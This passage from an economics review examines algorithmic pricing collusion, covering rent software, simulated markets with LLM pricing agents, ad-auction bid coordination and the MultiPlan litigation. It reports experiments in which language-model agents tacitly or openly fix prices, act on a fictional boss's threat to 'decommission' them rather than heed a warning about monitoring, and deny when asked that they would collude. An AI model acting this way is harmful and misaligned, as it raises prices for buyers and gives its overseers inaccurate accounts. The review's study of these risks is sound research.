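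Sellers don't need to pool data for this to work, or even use the same vendor. The vendor supplies a ready-made strategy that many sellers might not have thought of themselves. The timing of adoption is probably the weakest part of the evidence, because a seller may turn to resetting just when a price war has become unbearable, and prices might have recovered somewhat anyway.

### What the studies can separate

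The studies are strongest at controlling for differences between firms that adopt software and firms that don't. Calder-Wang and Kim compare each building with its own past, and Assad and colleagues rely on decisions made at headquarters. Less careful comparisons are easy to overinterpret. In a project at the UC Berkeley School of Information, RealPage use predicted higher rents, but the team said it was unclear whether coordination was the reason. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) nevertheless includes that project in a "well-supported consensus" that the software raises rents above competitive levels. The same review cites analyses of the 2017 acquisition that found no rise in market-wide rents. This could be because landlords weren't coordinating, or just because RealPage hadn't yet combined the two programs.

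Separating coordination from efficiency is harder. The recession shows that efficiency explains some of the effect on rents, while the petrol stations without rivals suggest that it wasn't the main reason for higher fuel margins. Software that pools data may also lead better-informed landlords to choose different rents even if each cares only about its own profit, so a finding that pooled data changed rents wouldn't be enough to prove collusion. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), sets out to separate this effect from collusion in the apartment market.

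Bans on the software could provide a better test, because a city's decision to ban it doesn't depend on any one landlord's plans. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) lists bans that took effect in San Francisco in October 2024, San Diego in June 2025 and Berkeley in January 2026. Calder-Wang and Kim's data end in 2019 and the Council's estimate is for 2023, so both predate these bans.

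The effect of a ban would be easy to miss in citywide figures. If a third of a city's apartments used the software and a ban removed the whole 1.4 percent markup, the average rent would fall by less than half a percent. To detect it, a researcher would need rents for individual buildings and a record of which ones had used the software. Comparison cities have also been harder to choose since RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, which applies nationwide.

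## Language models as pricing agents

The field studies of rents, fuel and online shops all concern older software. To study what happens when rivals let language models set their prices, researchers have mostly used simulated markets, where they can calculate the competitive price exactly.

The method predates language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, compete repeatedly in such a market. The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. They answered a price cut with a phase of punishment and then gradually returned to the high price, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts.

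The usual objection is that this takes far too long to matter. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained similar programs for *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Following Calvano and colleagues, they waited until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, which is 274 years at one price change a day.

### GPT-4 in a two-firm market

Language models have already learned from large amounts of text, so a firm can use one for pricing without further training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in a market closely modelled on the one Calvano and colleagues used. It has two firms, and each unit costs 1 to make. If a firm charges p and its rival charges P, the firm sells to a share

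exp(8 − 4p) / (exp(8 − 4p) + exp(8 − 4P) + 1)

of customers, where the final 1 represents those who buy nothing. The competitive price is 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is 1.92. Each firm earns about 50 percent more at the monopoly price.

A separate GPT-4 agent set each firm's price for 300 periods. Before each decision, it received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Fish and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit. They did not explain how demand worked, mention that the rival was a computer or suggest cooperating.

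The study compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. The profit version added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The sales version added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. In the last 50 periods, agents with the sales version charged 1.69 on average. Agents with the profit version charged significantly more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit. When asked, agents with the profit version also said that a lower price usually sells more, so the sales version did not teach the agents anything new.

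Fish and colleagues have since found prices above the competitive level with GPT-5.2 as well. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker result. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit version, but in only 29 percent with the sales version, where the average price was below the competitive level.

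### Fear of price wars

The agents may have set high prices to avoid a price war. Of about 88,000 sentences in GPT-4's plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. These sentences were more common with the profit version of the prompt.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether these sentences affected prices. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

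The worry about price wars therefore contributed to the high prices, but its effect was small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

The evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the profit version, when a rival's price was lower by 1, the agent's next price was lower by about 0.1, or about 0.2 in total counting later periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. But a firm in this market that cared only about its current profit would cut its price by about 0.4, so the agents responded more mildly than ordinary competitors would. By Dorner's test, which is whether a firm sacrifices profit to punish a rival, this isn't evidence of collusion.

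### Agents with different goals and data

Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' patience, data and software because real competitors are rarely as alike as two copies of GPT-4 with the same instructions.

In theory, such differences should make collusion harder. One impatient firm is enough to prevent it, and a firm that can't see its rival's prices may miss a price cut. In the two-firm example from the introduction, the δ needed for collusion rises from 0.53 to 0.69 if a firm has only a 50 percent chance of noticing that its rival has cheated.

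Keppo and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, in the same market that Fish and colleagues used. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. They instructed patient agents to value next period's profit at 95 percent of this period's, and short-sighted agents to ignore the future.

| The two agents | Average price | Above competitive price |
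|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning program | 1.51 to 1.58 | 2% to 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% |

Prices were lower when the pricing agents differed in goals, data or type of software, but not when they differed in size. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family did, however, take more than twice as long to settle on a price as two models of equal size.

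In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs of each combination, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Making one of them short-sighted reduced the average price to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one of them reduced it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count both as weaker collusion, and buyers did pay less, but the firms probably earned more because their prices were closer to the monopoly price. If both charge 2.31, each earns about 0.24 per period, while at 2.00 each earns 0.33, almost the full monopoly profit of 0.34.

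### Markets with models from different companies

Unlike these tests, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put models from different AI companies in the same market. It used four firms and four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee shortened the profit prompt and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Each of the eleven combinations ran 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

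With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In the table, the firms' gain is 0 percent at the competitive profit and 100 percent at the monopoly profit. Buyers' surplus is 0 percent at the monopoly price and 100 percent at the competitive price.

| Models in the market | Average price | Firms' gain | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
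| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 32% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 69% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 15% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 85% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 91% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

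When each of the four models faced only copies of itself, Claude and Gemini captured most of the possible gain from collusion, and DeepSeek captured about a quarter. The GPT firms' prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurt both buyers and the firms.

Mixing models could raise or lower prices. Replacing two of four DeepSeek firms with Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82, and Gemini and Claude together captured more of the gain than either did alone. Most effects of mixing are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest exception is the market with one of each of the four models, which came close to competition. Firms there gained less than in the average same-model market.

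Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini firms started at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Firms that share a model can thus arrive at a common price, the first problem a cartel faces, without communicating. That price can also be bad for the firms. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit.

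In most markets with Gemini or Claude, prices fell for about 30 periods and then almost stopped moving. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, the firm lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. For Claude firms, the figure was 18 percent. The high prices seem to have lasted mainly because the agents had stopped reacting, whereas in theory punishment holds a cartel together. A firm that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period.

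The DeepSeek firms took some advantage of this. In markets with two Gemini firms and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. The Gemini firms' higher prices kept the market price up, but the DeepSeek firms got most of the benefit and earned more.

### One model with different information

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mostly used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and varied how they connected it to the market. In their main market, two firms sell identical products, and the firm with the lower price gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10, and customers pay up to 0.36. Competition should push prices almost to cost.

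In one set-up, the model received every price that both firms had charged in the last 100 periods and chose a new price each period. Two such agents kept prices high, leaving buyers with 15 percent of the total gains from trade. In another, the model received a summary of its own past results but not its rival's prices. Every 25 periods it assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and a random draw using those probabilities set the price in each period. Prices fell almost to cost, and buyers kept 95 percent of the gains.

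Further tests in the kind of market Fish and colleagues used suggest that high prices depend mainly on the information the models are given. Asking the models for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or summarising the history instead of listing every period, roughly halved the markup above the competitive price. Each test had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

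When agents with different set-ups met in the market for identical products, one often held a high price while the other sold just below it. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor and harvest". In one run where both agents could see each other's prices, the market price settled at about 0.356. When one agent could not see its rival's prices, the average price fell to 0.26, still more than twice the cost. The agent without that information still took 71 percent of the profit, because it could tell from its own sales that high prices were working. Each of these mixed tests was a single 300-period run, so the results show that such outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how often they occur.

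### Does a shared model make collusion worse?

The experiments don't support a general rule that firms collude more when they all use the same model than when they use different ones. On average, Lee's firms captured 40 percent of the possible gain in same-model markets and 31 percent in mixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied two-firm markets in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, that paper also found broadly similar levels of collusion in same-model and mixed pairs.

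Buyers did better in Lee's mixed markets than the profit comparison suggests. The average price in the table is 2.08 for the four same-model markets and 1.72 for the seven mixed ones. Most of that gap comes from GPT, which charged the most when it faced only copies of itself. Without the markets that include GPT, the averages are 1.90 and 1.82.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, and suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms. They mainly varied the agents' goals, the information the agents had and whether they were language models at all. Lee, whose results seem to conflict with theirs, held those constant and varied the language model. Keppo and colleagues also found almost no change in price in their test of a larger and a smaller model, which is the closest of their tests to Lee's study.

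Bichler and colleagues' results fit this reading, since one model produced both high and low prices depending on the information it received. Two shops that use the same model with different data might therefore compete harder than two shops that use different models with the same data. Using a wider variety of models doesn't reliably lower prices alone. In Lee's experiment, buyers would pay more if half the firms in an all-DeepSeek market switched to Gemini.

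If every shop in a town uses the same model, such as Claude Haiku, the town's prices depend heavily on one company's product. Lee expects the ranking of models to change quickly as companies release new ones, so the next update could raise or lower prices at every shop.

### Agents that can message each other

In the experiments so far, the agents could affect each other only through prices, so any collusion was tacit. Agents that can exchange messages sometimes agree on prices openly.

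*emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated market with an optional chat channel. The models had the goal of maximising profit and no instruction to collude. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. One seller proposed to another that they "set all asks at 63 next cycle" and that nobody undercut. The prompt described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, which may have made the models less likely to consider whether price-fixing was legal.

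Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported a similar result in a 2026 article about Claude Opus 4.6 and Vending-Bench, the company's vending-machine simulation. Fish and colleagues write that the models in that experiment colluded by communicating in ways other than through prices. They suggest that collusion could therefore be worse in real markets than in their own experiment, which blocked those channels.

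Messages may matter most when there are many sellers. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with people in which preset announcements helped sellers collude only in two-firm markets, while free conversation also helped in larger markets.

The written record of an open deal is much better evidence of an agreement than the private notes of an agent that colludes tacitly. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs that ended near the competitive price. GPT agents charged the highest prices of all when they faced only each other, but words such as "collusion" appeared in just 0.1 percent of their notes.

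Asking the model directly whether it will collude is not a reliable test either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion with other sellers, it said no. That version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, which had set prices above the competitive level in their experiment.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, since each firm sells one product, costs never change and no firm has stock to clear. Fish and colleagues found that supracompetitive prices survived random changes in demand and differences in product quality. Bichler and colleagues found them even where the cheaper firm takes every customer, which should give firms a strong incentive to undercut each other. These tests make it less likely that the result depends on one convenient market design, but they don't measure how large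 the effect would be in a real market. A real manager would probably also step in if a price of 3.00 were ruining the business, but might lower it only to the monopoly price.

Another objection is that most of the markets have only two sellers. Keppo and colleagues tested markets with up to five and concluded that collusion weakens after the third. But they compared every market with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The table compares each of their results with the competitive price for that market.

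| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Collusion weakens with four or five sellers but doesn't disappear. Keppo and colleagues report a five-seller price only 3 percent above the competitive level, but by the correct benchmark it is about 15 percent above. Even 15 percent may be too low, because prices in those markets never settled and the estimate uses the lowest seller's final price. Lee's four Claude firms priced much closer to the monopoly level. All of these experiments had far fewer sellers than a large online marketplace.

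Lee's models were also cheap ones with little or no reasoning, and reasoning may lead to higher prices. In a study by Hillenbrand and colleagues, language models chose pricing rules for two competing online sellers. Reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than human sellers did, while models without reasoning reached low prices. The reasoning models more often chose rules that copied the rival's last move, and the others more often chose to undercut. In Bichler and colleagues' single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, however, prices were a little lower with reasoning switched on.

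Small changes in wording also have large effects, so it is hard to say what a typical firm's agent would do. Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion pushed most prices down almost to cost. Fish and colleagues see this sensitivity as a problem in itself, because an innocent prompt could give a merchant a collusive agent. Competition between prompts might limit this. When Fish and colleagues paired the two versions, the agent with the sales version charged less and earned more than its rival, so a firm that tried both might prefer the sales version. However, both agents still set prices above the competitive level.

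Finally, nearly all the experiments fix the number of firms, whereas high prices in a real market attract new firms. Garra added a seller that behaved randomly, and prices fell below the competitive level for that market. This suggests that an unpredictable newcomer can disrupt the agents, but a random seller is a poor substitute for a firm that enters to profit from high prices. Such a firm might undercut everyone, or it might use the same model to set its prices.

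## Bidding and buying through the same adviser

Buyers can share an adviser too, and they gain when prices fall. The simplest case is an auction in which one agent bids for several competitors.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder acting alone does best to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose two of the agent's clients value an item at 10 and 8, and an outsider values it at 5. If the agent bids 10 and 8 for its clients, the first client wins and pays 8. If the agent withholds the second client's bid, the first client still wins but pays only 5, gaining 3 at the seller's expense.

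This arrangement is more stable than most price cartels. If the second client cheats by bidding 8, it still loses to the bid of 10, so it gains nothing. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the agent could get the first client the same low price only by bidding just over 5, and the second client could then win with a bid of 6. In either auction, the second client gets nothing for holding back, so it needs another reason to use the agent, such as winning other auctions at low prices.

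### Agencies that bid for several advertisers

Search engines auction the advertising slots on their results pages, and large advertisers often leave the bidding to marketing agencies. Competing advertisers can end up using the same agency. In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) model an agency that chooses its clients' bids to maximise their total profit. The only constraint on the agency is that no client could make more profit by leaving and bidding alone.

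The usual format is the generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. Bidding the full value of a click is no longer the best strategy, because a lower slot at a lower price can be more profitable. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, an advertiser bids

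v − (x/X)(v − B),

where v is what a click is worth to it, x is the number of clicks its slot brings, X is the number for the slot above, and B is the next bid down. At that bid, the advertiser would be equally happy with its own slot or with paying its own bid for the slot above.

In the main example, four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, and a click is worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the five advertisers. One agency bids on behalf of the first and third advertisers. The table leaves out the highest bid because nobody pays it.

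| Advertiser | Bid when all compete | Bid with disguised coordination | Bid with open coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3.15 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Third (client) | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Fourth | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Fifth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Search engine's revenue* | *96* | *86* | *82* |

The agency disguises the coordination by bidding for the third advertiser as if a click were worth 2 to it instead of 3. An observer who sees only one auction can't tell this from honest bidding. The second advertiser, which isn't a client, now pays 0.50 less for each of its 10 clicks. Because its own slot is cheaper, it competes less hard for the top one and lowers its bid by 0.25. That saves the agency's first client 5 on its 20 clicks. The search engine loses 10 in total, and half of that goes to the second advertiser.

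Competition between agencies is only a partial remedy. If one agency bid for everyone except the third advertiser, revenue would fall to 60. Revenue would partly recover if one agency had the top two advertisers and another had the bottom two. But if one agency had the first and fourth and the other had the second and fifth, there would be no stable set of bids, and the agencies might revise their bids in endless cycles.

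### How to recognise coordinated bids

A low bid alone is weak evidence of coordination, because only the advertiser knows what a click is worth to it. Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023), in *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, address this problem by comparing many auctions for the same keyword. The search engine multiplies each bid by a constantly updated quality score, so advertisers have to keep adjusting their bids. The researchers work backward from each bid, using the bidding formula, to calculate the value per click that it implies.

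When everyone in the example competes, the third advertiser's bids imply a value of 3 and the fourth's imply a value of 2. When the agency disguises its coordination, both advertisers' bids imply a value of 2, and the two values stay equal however the scores change. Real competitors' values would hardly ever match so closely. When the agency coordinates openly, the third advertiser's implied value is lower than the fourth's, even though the third advertiser has the better slot.

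The data cover 71 popular keywords on a major search engine in late 2010 and early 2011. For each keyword, one agency bid for exactly two advertisers. The bids fitted disguised coordination for 36 keywords, open coordination for 3 and competition for 32. The number of disguised cases may be too high, because the method puts a keyword in that group whenever it can't rule out equal implied values, so noisy data can look like coordination.

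For the 36 keywords, Decarolis and colleagues estimate that competitive bidding would have raised the search engine's revenue by up to 7.9 percent, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 10.4 percent. Advertisers who were not the agency's clients also paid less, and they accounted for about three-quarters of the difference.

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) studies a much larger set of nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Seven networks owned most of the agencies and bought more during those years. Each purchase could immediately put competing advertisers under the same network. Revenue in any one advertising market was too small to have caused the purchases, so they are good evidence of how concentration affects revenue. In the affected markets, the average rise in concentration reduced Google's revenue by about 11 percent.

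The fall came from cheaper clicks, with no clear change in the number of keywords or searches. Withholding bids is one explanation. But a large network can also combine its clients' data to improve their quality scores, which makes clicks cheaper without weakening competition. It may also have more bargaining power with Google. The 11 percent is therefore an estimate of concentration's effect, and coordinated bidding may account for only part of it. The estimate also leaves out Google's responses, such as higher minimum prices and fewer slots.

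### Automated bidding tools

Many advertisers no longer choose individual bids. They give a program a budget and a goal, and it calculates a bid for each auction. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) notes that either the advertising platform or an outside company may own the program. If the platform owns it, the adviser is also the auctioneer. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes one common method, in which the platform takes the most an advertiser is willing to pay in each auction, multiplies it by the same number between 0 and 1, and bids the result.

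A platform has little reason to hold back its advertisers' bids, because lower prices reduce its revenue. The more likely danger is that the platform gains at the advertisers' expense. The American Economic Association quotes Decarolis as warning that platforms could use such tools to bypass the agencies and keep their monopoly power.

An outside company has the opposite incentive. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that enters only the client with the highest value in each second-price auction, as in the example with values of 10 and 8. Each client wants to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than that value. With a widely used family of bidding algorithms, the clients together eventually win at least as much value as they would by bidding independently. Each client is also sure to earn at least as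 much profit if the clients are strong enough compared with outsiders, which is always true once the agent has enough clients.

Guan and colleagues present this as a better service for advertisers. The same method would suit a company with several advertising campaigns, since it has no reason to bid against itself. The algorithm works the same way whether the campaigns belong to one company or several, so an investigator would need to know who the clients are as well as how the software bids.

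### Language models in a two-sided market

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models play both sides of a simulated metals market. Five sellers valued each lot at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. Each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the price halfway between them. The sellers all ran GPT-4.1 and could message one another only in some sessions.

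| Conditions for sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could send messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices. Their average profit was lower, although the margins of error overlap. Judging by profit divided by the margin per lot, they sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with 79 when they couldn't communicate. When a fictional chief executive threatened to "decommission" them, they sold only about 23. The buyers were also language models, and many evidently refused to pay the higher prices.

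Warning sellers that the exchange was monitoring messages lowered the price, but the warning had almost no effect when their boss was also pressuring them. If a firm tells its agent to obey the law but also threatens it over margins, the agent may therefore act on the threat instead.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but this benchmark is weak. With five buyers, five sellers and one lot each, any price between $80 and $100 lets everyone trade. A price of $96 might just mean the sellers bargained harder. The messages and the sellers' written plans are better evidence of collusion than the prices.

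### Trading programs and their two routes

Traders in financial markets can also coordinate by holding back. Suppose several traders know what a share is worth. Each wants to buy when the price is too low, but buying pushes the price up and leaves less profit for the others. They would earn more as a group if each traded less. The market price would then reflect less of what they know.

In a study from the Wharton School, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that self-learning programs can reach this outcome in two ways without communicating. When there is little random trading by others, the programs can learn to punish excessive trading by all trading aggressively for a while if the price suggests that someone has traded too much. When random trading is heavy, a learning bias can have the same effect. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck wrongly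 stops placing large orders. Programs that share this bias all end up trading cautiously, even if none of them monitors the others.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests whether the threat of punishment by a rival is what keeps trading low. The test copies a running market, forces one trader in the copy to place a more aggressive order, and checks whether its rival reacts. In the paper's two-trader market, a cartel would trade about a quarter less than competing traders and earn 12.5 percent more. Q-learning programs moved 86 percent of the way from the competitive level of trading to the cartel level, yet the rival did not react to the aggressive order, and the trader that placed it profited. Programs that counted only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. When there was little random trading, rivals did react, but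 too weakly to make the aggressive order unprofitable.

What a regulator should do depends on this distinction. Tran and Yu found that the bias disappeared under a different learning method, which also updates the program on what its untried orders would have earned. That method wouldn't address deliberate punishment. Language models don't necessarily have the same bias, since GPT-5.5 traded at about the competitive level. In pricing markets, only one of the nine language-model set-ups that Tran and Yu tested without further training punished price cuts, which supports the earlier doubts about how far such agents enforce high prices.

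### MultiPlan and payments to doctors

The largest legal fight over buyers sharing an adviser is in American health care. When a patient sees a doctor who has no contract with the patient's insurer, the insurer must decide how much of the bill to pay. Many insurers use recommendations from MultiPlan, now called Claritev. Doctors and hospitals allege that MultiPlan combined sensitive data from about 700 health plans, and that rival insurers used its algorithm to hold payments down. According to HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*, the plaintiffs say MultiPlan handled claims worth more than 80 percent of commercial out-of-network payments in 2019. They also say damages could exceed $100 billion, before the tripling that American antitrust law allows.

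An insurer would like to pay doctors less even without a conspiracy, but competition for customers limits how much it can cut. Doctors may bill patients for the amount the insurer doesn't cover, and employers may avoid a plan that leaves their staff with large bills. If all the big insurers cut payments together, none of them looks worse to employers than the others. The American Medical Association's *Physicians will get their day in court to challenge insurer price-fixing* says that the defendants used to compete on out-of-network payments and agreed to stop.

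MultiPlan's fee depends on how much less the insurer pays than the doctor billed, so it earns more when doctors receive less, whether or not the insurers are colluding. The vendor in Harrington and Ortner's model charged a fixed fee, so it had no reason to move the average price away from the competitive level.

The company denies wrongdoing, saying that it only makes recommendations and insurers decide what to pay. It also argued that underpayment doesn't injure doctors, because they can bill their patients for the difference. That would shift the harm to patients. In June 2025 Judge Matthew Kennelly, who oversees the combined federal cases in Illinois, let the main antitrust claims proceed. A year later he refused to let the defendants argue that improper billing by doctors should bar the doctors' claims.

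Other courts have been less receptive. Becker's *What to know about MultiPlan's litigation saga* reports that a California judge dismissed a hospital group's suit in 2024, after MultiPlan argued that payment rates weren't prices under the state's antitrust law. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a related claim by anaesthetists against UnitedHealthcare. The *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a filing in a similar case against MultiPlan's competitor Zelis, quotes the court as calling the use of a vendor to offer lower rates "run-of-the-mill business practice". The Zelis judge nevertheless let that case continue in March.

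The Illinois litigation is still growing and has 36 test cases. HFMA reports that the first trials should begin in early 2028. Arizona filed its own suit in June 2026. *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"* (Romero, 2026) describes another complaint, which alleges that payments fell even at insurers that never used MultiPlan. This could happen if those insurers followed the lower going rate, just as landlords without pricing software can charge more when their competitors do. MultiPlan has received a grand jury subpoena from the Justice Department but says the department has never told it that it is a target.

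### Why paying less can do harm

Collusion that lowers the price buyers pay can still do harm, because in most markets sellers offer less when the price falls. The auction with values of 10, 8 and 5 leaves out this effect. The item still goes to the client who values it most, and the winner gains exactly what the seller loses.

Wages are the clearest example. Suppose each worker produces $20 of output an hour and the number of people willing to work equals the hourly wage in dollars, so 20 people will work for $20 but only 10 will work for $10. Employers who compete bid the wage up to $20 and hire all 20 people. If they set wages together, perhaps through a common adviser, they profit most by paying $10 and hiring 10. The employers gain $100 an hour, while the workers lose $150, counting both the pay cut for the ten who stay and the loss to the ten who no longer work. Output also halves,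 so the employers' customers may pay more.

Coordination among buyers can be easier to justify when the seller is powerful. Google earned at least three-quarters of American search advertising revenue in 2016–18. Decarolis and Rovigatti argue that advertisers in competitive industries would pass much of their savings on to consumers. But the agencies keep some of the savings, since their fees come to about 17 percent of advertising spending. A search engine with less revenue might also invest less in its service.

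The defence makes a similar argument about health care. BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes a statement that the MultiPlan lawsuits "will only serve to increase health care cost for employers and patients". Lower payments could reduce premiums, but Arizona's attorney general says the payments sometimes fell below the cost of treatment and made care harder to get. A patient who saves on premiums might still be worse off if fewer doctors will see them or if a doctor bills them for the unpaid balance.

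## Dividing markets and customers

Rivals can also stop competing by dividing the market, with each firm keeping to its own products, areas or customers. Each firm can then charge what a monopolist would in its part of the market, so the firms never have to agree on a price.

An agreement to divide markets is simple to run, because each firm needs to know only the costs and demand in its own territory. Cheating is also easy to notice, because a supplier whose largest customer starts buying from a competitor knows the agreement has been broken. Secret discounts under a price-fixing agreement are harder to detect, since a firm that loses sales to them may blame weak demand.

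### Two firms and two products

Suppose two firms can each make products A and B. Each product sells for 100 − Q/2, where Q is the two firms' combined output of it. Each unit of A costs the first firm 40 and the second firm 50, and for B the costs are reversed. The firms choose quantities, as in Cournot competition. If a firm's unit cost is c and its rival makes q units, its most profitable output is 100 − c − q/2. When both firms choose output this way, each makes 46.7 units of the product it can make for 40 and 26.7 of the other.

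| | Both firms sell both products | Each firm specialises |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Average cost per unit | 43.6 | 40 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' surplus, both products | 2,689 | 1,800 |

Specialising lowers costs, since the cheaper producer makes every unit, but the price rises anyway. Buyers lose 889, and the firms together gain 711.

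A firm that broke the arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product would earn an extra 200 for one period. If the rival responded by competing in both products from then on, the firm would earn 356 less in every later period. Division can therefore last if δ, the firms' patience, is at least 0.36.

The cost difference keeps that threshold low. If every unit cost both firms 50, division would require a δ of 0.69, while selling both products and each making half of a monopolist's output would require only 0.53. A firm gains 312.5 by entering a market it had left, twice as much as it gains by cheating in both markets when it already has half of each. With equal costs, division is therefore easier to sustain only if firms are more than twice as likely to notice cheating when markets are divided as when they are shared.

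### When firms do better by knowing less

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, show that cartel members who divide the market can be worse off when they see each other's prices and sales, although economists usually assume that this information helps cartels. A firm that stays out of a rival's territory may have little use for information about it, but a firm that is thinking of cheating can use that information to decide when and how to enter.

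For example, suppose two shops in different towns sell the same product, and each has agreed to sell only in its own town. The product costs nothing to make. Each town buys s − p units at price p, where s is 8 or 12 with equal probability in each period. A shop sees demand in its own town before setting its price, so it charges 4 or 6 and earns 16 or 36, an average of 26. A shop that enters the other town can take all the customers there by charging slightly less, but from then on both shops charge zero everywhere.

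A shop that also sees demand in the other town will wait until demand there is strong, then charge just under 6 there and gain 36. A shop without that information does best to charge just under 4, which gains 24 on average. The division therefore requires a δ of 0.58 if the shops see demand in each other's towns, but only 0.48 if they don't.

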